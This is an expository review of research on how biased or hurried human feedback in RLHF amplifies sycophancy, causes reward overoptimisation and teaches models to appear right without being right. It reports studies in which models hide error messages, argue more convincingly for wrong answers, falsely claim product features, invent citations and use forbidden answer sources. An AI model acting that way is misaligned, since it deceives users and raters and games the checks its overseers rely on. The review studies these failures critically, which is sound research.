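In this proof, the labels on the problem requests are weak, but they still depend on which world is the true one. Gaikwad's abstract compares bad feedback to a compass that points the wrong way, which can be a much worse problem than weak labels. Suppose 60% of raters choose the smoother summary when it is better, and 60% also choose it when it is worse because they miss the error. The labels then look the same in both worlds, so collecting more of them cannot show which summary is better.

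Finding such requests is hard for the same reason. One of Gaikwad's suggestions is to train two preference models on different views of the data and flag requests on which they disagree. If the same misconception shaped both sets of labels, the two models will agree and the request will go unflagged.

### When is a floor permanent?

A floor is permanent if two targets call for different behaviour but lead raters to give the same labels with the same probabilities, as with the two summaries.

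*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) proves a version of this condition, but also makes the broader claim that human supervision leaves a permanent error whenever it does not fully convey the target. It supports this claim with six mathematical frameworks. The main theorem assumes that every model that best fits human feedback is worse than the best possible model by at least some fixed amount. It concludes that a learner fitting human feedback ends up at least that much worse, which is correct but adds little to the assumption. The information-theoretic version again has a single signal for each target.

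Rodriguez Dominguez's theorem about RLHF is wrong. It states that any bias that varies between policies makes the learned policy worse than the best one, but when the policy maximises the learned reward, bias does harm only if it changes which answer ranks first. Suppose answers A and B are worth 2 and 1, and raters give A an undeserved bonus of 1. The learned rewards are 3 and 1, so the policy still chooses A. It would also choose A if raters instead gave B a bonus of 0.5.

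The experiments provide little evidence of an error that more labels cannot remove. On real preference data, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 300. With human labels alone, the models predicted the preferred answer 40% to 44% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Adding a signal from another small language model raised this to between 44% and 47%. Because the models still did worse than chance after 1,000 pairs, their results cannot show how much error would remain with unlimited data.

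Rodriguez Dominguez makes a stronger case that other sources of evidence can remove the error floor. Running a program or looking up a fact can distinguish two answers that raters treat alike.

### Does limited capacity explain sycophancy?

Cao connects the capacity limit to sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Cao divides the information a trained model absorbs from its data into a part about the hidden targets and the rest. Capacity limits the first part, so Cao reasons that further optimisation must fit regularities of the channel, such as raters' habits.

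Only the limit on the first part is proved, and it rises with every additional label. The remainder measures how much the model depends on chance features of one dataset, such as which raters happened to make mistakes, so it doesn't correspond to sycophancy. If all raters mildly prefer agreement, that preference would appear in any dataset they produced, and a model could learn it without increasing the remainder. Cao describes the connection as consistent with reports of sycophancy, but it remains an interpretation.

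Capacity also does not measure the direction of errors. A rater who always picks the worse answer conveys one bit per label, as much as a perfect rater, because a learner with information about this habit could reverse every label. A reward model trained in the usual way lacks that information and would learn to prefer the worse answers. The floor is calculated for a learner that makes the best possible use of the labels, so real errors can be far larger than the floor even when capacity is high.

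Researchers have not measured the capacity of raters who compare answers from language models, and Cao lists this as future work. In the experiment with tilted lines, Xing estimates that each choice carried 0.33 bits about which line was closer to the target. In *JudgmentBench*, where raters compared text, they were right 66.9% of the time. A rough calculation, assuming they were equally reliable on every pair, gives about 0.08 bits per comparison about which answer was better. Cao's formula needs a different quantity, the information each label carries about the target behind all the comparisons. Nobody has yet defined that target precisely enough to measure this information.

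## How does optimisation turn a small tilt in the reward into a change in behaviour?

Suppose that, 52.5% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits those choices scores agreeing answers only 0.1 higher. If training then pushes hard enough towards high reward, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time can end up agreeing 76% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the mathematics of this step and tests part of it on public reward models.

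### How training reweights answers

RLHF maximises average reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the best ones for a given request would be

new probability = starting probability × e^(λ × reward) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(λ × reward) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as (1/λ) × (ln(new probability / starting probability) + ln Z). Substituting that into the objective leaves

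(1/λ) × ln Z − (1/λ) × KL(policy, ideal policy)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when the policy matches the ideal one and negative otherwise, so the ideal policy scores higher than any other.

If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 more than every correcting answer, training with λ = 2 multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by e², or about 7.39. Their weight rises from 0.30 to 2.22 while the weight of correcting answers stays at 0.70, so the model now agrees 2.22 / 2.92 = 76% of the time. The penalty keeps the model from going further, because agreeing every time would raise the average reward from 0.76 to 1 but raise the penalty from 0.22 to 0.60.

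When the reward gap is constant, the same result is simpler in log odds:

new log odds of agreeing = starting log odds + λ × reward gap

Only the product of λ and the gap matters, so a gap of 0.1 with λ = 20 has the same effect as a gap of 1 with λ = 2. A large λ can therefore turn a slight preference in the votes into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. They acknowledge that real training meets neither condition, so it only approximates this result.

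### Which behaviours grow?

The same reweighting applies to any behaviour that someone can score, such as length, hedging or agreement. Write g for the behaviour and w for the weight e^(λ × reward). After training, the average of g is the starting model's average of g × w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in behaviour = Cov(g, w) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights, so a behaviour grows exactly when it goes together with the weight. It does not have to be what raters rewarded. If agreeing answers happen to be warmer and the reward favours warmth, agreement will grow too.

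For a behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, with starting frequency p, the result becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / Z

where w₁ is the average weight of answers that show the behaviour and w₀ the average weight of those that do not. In the example this is 0.21 × 6.39 / 2.92 = 0.46, which takes agreement from 30% to 76%. When λ is small, the weights are close to 1 + λ × reward, and the change is roughly λ × p × (1 − p) × the gap in average reward. With λ = 0.1, agreement in the example would rise by about two percentage points.

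When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward, but when it is strong, the direction can depend on a few answers with unusually high rewards. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreeing answers always score 1, while corrections usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. The next table works through this example, assuming that one correction in a hundred scores 5.

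| λ | Average weight of agreeing answers | Average weight of corrections | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 39% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.47 | 32% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 221 | 1.4% |

Agreement first rises, because the average agreeing answer scores higher, and then almost disappears as training concentrates on the rare excellent corrections. The opposite case, in which a few agreeing answers have the exceptional scores, is more worrying. A developer who compared average rewards, or tried a little training, would conclude that training reduces agreement, but stronger training would bring it back and make it dominant.

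### Does a settled answer resist the push?

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears when the model is confident in an answer regardless of what the user believes.

A settled answer delays the change in behaviour but does not prevent it, because the log odds move by the same amount wherever the model starts. In the running example, where λ times the gap is 2, a model that starts by agreeing 0.1% of the time ends at 0.7%, and one that starts at 1% ends at 7%. If λ times the gap is 5, the model that starts at 1% ends at 60%.

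A model can also give up an answer it holds firmly when a user suggests a different one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly 13 versions of open models held their answers to multiple-choice questions, then had a simulated user suggest a wrong option. When the suggestion ("I think the answer is B") came with the question, post-trained models rarely gave up their firmest answers. When the same sentence came after the model had answered, these models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first got right. Every post-trained OLMo-2 version gave up even its firmest answers every time, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up about a quarter of its firmest answers.

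This is consistent with the formula, because p is the chance that the model agrees with this user given the whole conversation, including the user's objection. A developer therefore cannot infer p from the model's accuracy or confidence on plain questions.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can use a reward model without training the policy any further. They sample N answers to a request, score them all and return the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues show that, barring ties,

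change in behaviour = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. This is another covariance with a weight that grows with reward, and here it describes the method exactly rather than an ideal limit.

In the running example, the selected answer is a correction only if all N candidates are corrections, so the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N. With four candidates that is 76%, the same as with λ = 2.

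The two methods differ in how they depend on the size of the score gap. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so agreement would still reach 76% if every agreeing answer scored just 0.001 higher than every correction. It can also make any kind of answer at most N times as common as before, so with four candidates, a model that agrees 1% of the time would agree at most 4% of the time.

### From votes to a tilted reward

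The reward model can learn whether raters prefer agreement or correction only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure rater bias by calculating the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each such pair, then averaging over the pairs. If giving each answer a single score can reproduce all the vote shares, this average equals the mean learned reward for agreeing answers minus the mean for corrections. In that case, weak optimisation increases agreement on a request if and only if the average is positive.

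Agreeing answers can win most of the votes against corrections and still have negative average log odds. Suppose 90% of them each get 60% of the votes, while the other 10%, perhaps because they are plainly dangerous, each get 2%. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but the average log odds are −0.02, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

When no single score fits the votes, a bias in them may not carry over to the fitted reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where the votes favour agreement on average but the fitted reward favours the opposite. They also prove that a large enough bias always carries over. If all the real and fitted vote shares lie between 10% and 90%, and the fit is off by two percentage points on average, then average log-odds above 0.22 in favour of agreement are enough. A 55.5% vote for the agreeing answer in every comparison would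 reach that level.

The measure shows which way raters lean but not why. Raters who pay less attention to quality can start to favour agreement even if they like it no more than before. Suppose a correction is truly better by 1, and a liking for agreement adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Those log odds are −0.5 for raters who respond to the whole difference in quality and +0.25 for raters who respond to a quarter of it. With λ = 2, the model that starts at 30% agreement would end at 14% with the first group's labels and 41% with the second group's.

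Shapira and colleagues suggest two other reasons why raters may favour agreement. Raters may find answers that agree with the user more supportive, or they may hold the same false belief as the user. If shared false beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they did not test this.

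### How often do real rewards favour agreement?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

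On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the other 60% to 70%, answers that corrected the user had the higher average reward, so optimising for it could reduce agreement overall. Whether it does depends on the size of the reward gaps and how often the starting model agrees, neither of which these percentages measure.

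Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to a different model's ordinary answers. Agreement rose with N on the prompts where the reward had favoured it and fell on the others. Some such pattern is expected from the formula, but the test also shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicts whether agreement will rise or fall in another model's ordinary answers. They also found more sycophancy in one model after reinforcement learning than before, but a single comparison is not enough to show that the tilt caused the increase.

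No people judged answers in these experiments. The reward models had learned from human comparisons, so raters' preferences are one possible source of the tilt. But a small reward model may not have learned that muscle cannot turn into fat, in which case it could score the confident wrong answer higher even if every rater had voted correctly. Larger and smaller models gave similar results, which is some evidence against this explanation, though 7 billion parameters is still small. To measure rater bias directly, researchers would need human votes on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them.

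Answers written under instructions to support the user probably also sound more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may have been responding to style. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The listed prompts include 1,817 in which the user's guess is correct. If the published shares count those, some of the reward for agreement was deserved.

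### Subtracting the tilt

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest to the ordinary trained policy in KL divergence. They prove that developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

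penalty = (1/λ) × ln(w₁ / w₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the running example the penalty is ½ × ln 7.39 = 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 30%. The reward can still separate better from worse answers within each group, so training keeps its other effects. A separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so they also derive a single one for all requests that contain a false belief.

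The correction is still hard to apply, despite the proof. Developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, including implicit agreement, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They also need to know which users are wrong, which takes the same fact-checking that hurried raters skip. Otherwise, penalising agreement with correct users would teach the model to contradict them. The penalty also only prevents an increase in agreement, so a model that already agreed too often would continue to do so.

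Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. The nearest evidence comes from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman looked for signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted a penalty from the reward when they found them. Optimising for the adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic.

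### When more reward means worse answers

Optimisation can also raise the learned reward while making answers worse overall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature. Suppose only the third answer has this feature, with a score of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

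| λ | Share of the worst answer | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one. Once the mediocre answer is nearly gone, the model can only earn more reward by giving the worst answer more often, so quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

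Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised a policy against those. The gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found

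- best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = a / 2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it limited the damage without making a given amount of training more useful.

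Simple noise in the learned reward cannot explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. More optimisation would still improve answers, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual answers, for which the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

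In this experiment the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as preferred, so the labels were perfectly consistent. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without human error. More labels or a larger reward model can narrow the gap between the reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues note is outside their study.

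Later work has extended these results but has not closed the second gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

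Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far training can go with a given number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% over that range. In their theory, the limit on KL divergence can rise by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in comparisons. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but this noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula and so had no preferred direction.

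Developers can also collect new labels during training, on the answers the policy is now writing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the last. Fresh labels can correct the reward model's mistakes about new kinds of answer, but they don't correct mistakes the raters themselves make.

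### How much does the preference stage change real models?

Preference training has had a small and inconsistent effect on sycophancy in the open models that researchers have followed through training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Scores after the previous stage, in which the models learn to imitate example answers, were already at least 92% of the scores after preference training. Yao and colleagues found that DPO made Tülu-3 less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, but made OLMo-2 more likely to.

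Yang and colleagues nevertheless found a tilt towards sycophancy in all three families. The preferred answers in the training data activated an internal marker of sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones. The formula suggests some possible reasons why this tilt had so little effect. One model already agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, so its score had little room to rise, and it did not change. Training may also have been too weak to amplify the tilt, or other features of the preferred answers may have counteracted it. Yang and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, and larger models with different training data may behave differently.

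### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

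OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

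Under the reweighting formula, a modest change in the reward mix could have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 lower than corrections, while user ratings score them 1 higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, agreeing answers score 0.2 lower overall, and at 40% they score 0.1 higher. With λ = 10, a model that initially agrees 30% of the time would end up agreeing about 5% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the weights.

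OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The account therefore supports the claim that user feedback contributed, but does not measure how much. It also does not show that users favoured agreeable answers because of limited judgement rather than a taste for flattery.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. The trial relied on the same kind of quick user reactions as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the flaws in those reactions.

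## Does training on hurried evaluations teach models to look right without being right?

A rater who has not read a lease can only judge how accurate a summary of it seems. If training rewards that impression, a model can score well by making the summary seem more accurate without making it more accurate. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about raters who see only part of what a model did.

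### Apparent value and true value

Lang and colleagues assume that a rater sees part of the model's work, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the work with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns the apparent value of each piece of work, which is the value a rater expects after seeing only part of it. This apparent value can be higher or lower than the work's true value.

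To describe what can go wrong, Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the trained policy more, on average, and its apparent value is higher.
- Overjustification means that raters underestimate the trained policy less, on average, but its true value is lower.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

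Their theorem covers a policy that has the highest possible apparent value. If this policy is not truly the best, and the best policy does not also have the highest apparent value, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds on average for any policy:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its left-hand side is larger. Its right-hand side must be larger too, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the apparent value is higher, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because the true value is lower.

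### Hiding a failure, or paying to prove a success

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a model installs software and the rater sees only a log. The model first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. The model can also hide error messages, which makes a failure worse by 1 point.

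If the log mentions only the driver, the rater thinks the model is equally likely to have stopped there (a total of 1) or hidden a failure (a total of −5), so the rater values the log at the average, −2.

| What the model does | True value on average | Apparent value on average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs only the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

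A failure that appears in the log gives a total of −4, while a hidden one looks to raters like −2, so hiding errors has the highest apparent value. This is deceptive inflation, because raters overestimate the policy's value by 1.5 on average, even though they are already fairly suspicious. Training would favour showing errors only if raters put the chance that a log with no mention of CUDA concealed a failure above five in six.

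Raters can also be too sceptical. In another example, the model has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth -1, and the two are again equally likely. The default log records only failures, so a success looks the same as not trying. A detailed log would prove the success, but the rater finds the log a nuisance, which reduces the value of the success by 1. Suppose the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model installed NumPy when the log does not mention it.

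| What the model does | True value on average | Apparent value on average |
|---|---|---|
| Does not try NumPy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tries it with the default log | 2 | −0.25 |
| Tries it with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training favours the detailed log, an example of overjustification, because it convinces a sceptical rater even though it lowers true value by 0.5. If the rater instead thought that silence meant success 90% of the time, they would value not trying at 4.5, and training would teach the model to skip the installation because the rater would usually assume it had succeeded.

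### What the theorem assumes about raters

The theorem holds however unreasonable raters' beliefs are, provided those beliefs depend only on what raters can see and do not change as the policy changes. In the CUDA example, a rater who learned that the model always tries CUDA and hides its failures would value a silent log at −5, and hiding errors would no longer be an advantage. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew the exact policy and its environment would value the policy correctly on average, even without seeing any of its work. Real raters may partly adapt as they see new kinds of answer, so the theorem probably describes the early rounds of training better than the later ones.

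The link to RLHF also assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that a given piece of work always looks the same to the rater. Hurried reading fits the last assumption only roughly. Someone who reads two pages of a ten-page lease resembles a rater who cannot see the other eight, but different raters will read different pages.

The theorem does not show when training will choose a worse policy, or how much worse it will be. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it as an inequality in which the trained policy's extra overvaluation must be at least as large as the true value it gives up. So if raters miss only small things, the loss is also small.

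A developer who knew raters' beliefs could try to correct for them. When Lang and colleagues gave a learning algorithm the exact beliefs of a simulated rater, it found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed. It failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the model was suppressing errors, so the algorithm could not infer from the ratings how much the rater disliked suppression. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further, but nobody has a reliable model of what real raters believe about text they have not checked.

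### Raters with three minutes, or ten

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used two tasks where the right answer is known. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

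Wen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. For reading, they used two reward models, one that imitated people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and a more general one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate people, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The verdicts from this method matched people's nearly as closely as people's matched each other's, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63.

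People then judged answers the models had given before and after training, without knowing which was which. For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students who knew Python well had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions and earned more when they were right.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
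|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' accuracy, before and after | 57.1%, 41.5% | 59.2%, 51.8% | 68.7%, 54.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Wen and colleagues summarise the last row as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

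With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. A 6-point rise in approval cannot alone explain an increase of almost 16 points in their error rate, so they must also have rejected more correct answers. Both good and bad arguments had apparently become harder to recognise.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Lack of effort does not explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes on both sets of answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

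In the reading task, the untrained model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot because they contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, wrong arguments were more consistent and came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or quoted selectively. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first. They also tended to pass the few tests that raters wrote themselves, so raters who relied on those tests approved them.

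Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to a subset of 160 questions. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The reading rewards had unusually severe flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that both reward models scored the model's argument without access to the story it was about. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

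The policy also received little of the story, because the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the cut ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. In their own runs with the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. A policy that cannot find the right answer can learn little except how to argue for a guess, so the setup partly explains why approval rose while accuracy did not.

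The reward model sees only the argument, so it resembles an extreme case of the rater in Lang and colleagues' theory. But in their theory the policy sees everything, while the policy in the reading experiment usually had no way to determine which answer was right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that RLHF teaches models to conceal mistakes they could have recognised.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional, since people who are short of time cannot check long documents either. That is a fair defence of limiting what the reward model sees, although their paper did not mention the limit. But they also hid most of the story from the policy, which is harder to defend this way because a developer who wanted good answers would supply the document.

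Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, while the newer model or the new prompts stopped accuracy from falling.

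They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Even if those answers had, users might still have been better off. Suppose raters accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment with this reward. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. If accuracy stayed at about 50%, that share would rise from 23% to 35%. The harm from a more persuasive model therefore depends heavily on whether it also becomes more accurate.

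The programming result is less affected, because the reward was based on running each program on real tests. However, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, so they cannot say how much of the effect would remain.

### Was haste the cause?

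Wen and colleagues gave every reader three minutes and every programmer ten, so their experiment cannot show whether raters with an hour would have accepted fewer wrong answers, or whether training would have made less difference to them. More time would probably have helped on the reading task, since an average passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read and the official answers came from people with no time limit. But even if more time helped raters in general, it might not close the gap between the two models.

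The time limit applied to the people who tested the models, not to those whose judgements trained them. The judgements behind the task-specific reward came from an earlier study, which set no time limit and told people to do their best. According to Chandna and colleagues, those people could not read the whole story either, so they lacked information rather than time. Chatbot Arena voters can take as long as they like, although many probably spend about a minute. Only the programming reward was modelled on people who check too little, and it used a fixed rule rather than their actual judgements.

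The experiment shows that training against an incomplete check can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people who have only a few minutes to judge them. The re-examination does not undermine those human judgements, and the programming task provides the better evidence of the effect. The experiment does not show that labels from hurried raters produce this effect, or that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy unchanged. The reading task is also not a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect in systems whose reward model has access to the source.

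### When users cannot check at all

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later study, is closer to Lang and colleagues' theory because the model has relevant facts that the user cannot see. It tested models in a simulated shop where the user sees only prices and asks whether a product has some feature. The model is told privately that the product has the feature or that it lacks it, or is not told either way. The models had been trained with RLHF on users' immediate satisfaction, before a buyer could discover that a claim was false.

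When its information stated that the feature was absent, Llama 3 8B claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Training therefore raised the log odds of the claim by similar amounts, about 2.8 and 3.0, much as the reweighting formula predicts for a constant reward gap. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. These estimates changed less than its claims to users, which suggests that training mainly changed what the model reported.

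This result fits deceptive inflation well, but it comes from missing information rather than haste. A user who sees only a price cannot check the feature, however long they look. The reward was also deliberately short-sighted.

This kind of failure can occur without human raters. Li, Liu and colleagues rewarded small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models for answering search questions correctly, regardless of how they got the answers, in a setting that included a forbidden source of answers. Use of the forbidden source rose from under 1% to nearly 100%, although the models usually did not hide it. Even a perfectly accurate check of the final answer can therefore reward breaking a rule that the check does not cover.

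Invented citations are a more everyday case, since a fake reference looks real until someone looks it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve versions of open models, from before and after post-training, 900 questions. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after, and asking for sources raised it sharply only in the post-trained models. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

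Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase invention most on the questions where inventing was most tempting, but it did not. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply citations simply because the user asked for them, even if raters never rewarded a fake one. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

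## What happens when errors are put into the labels on purpose?

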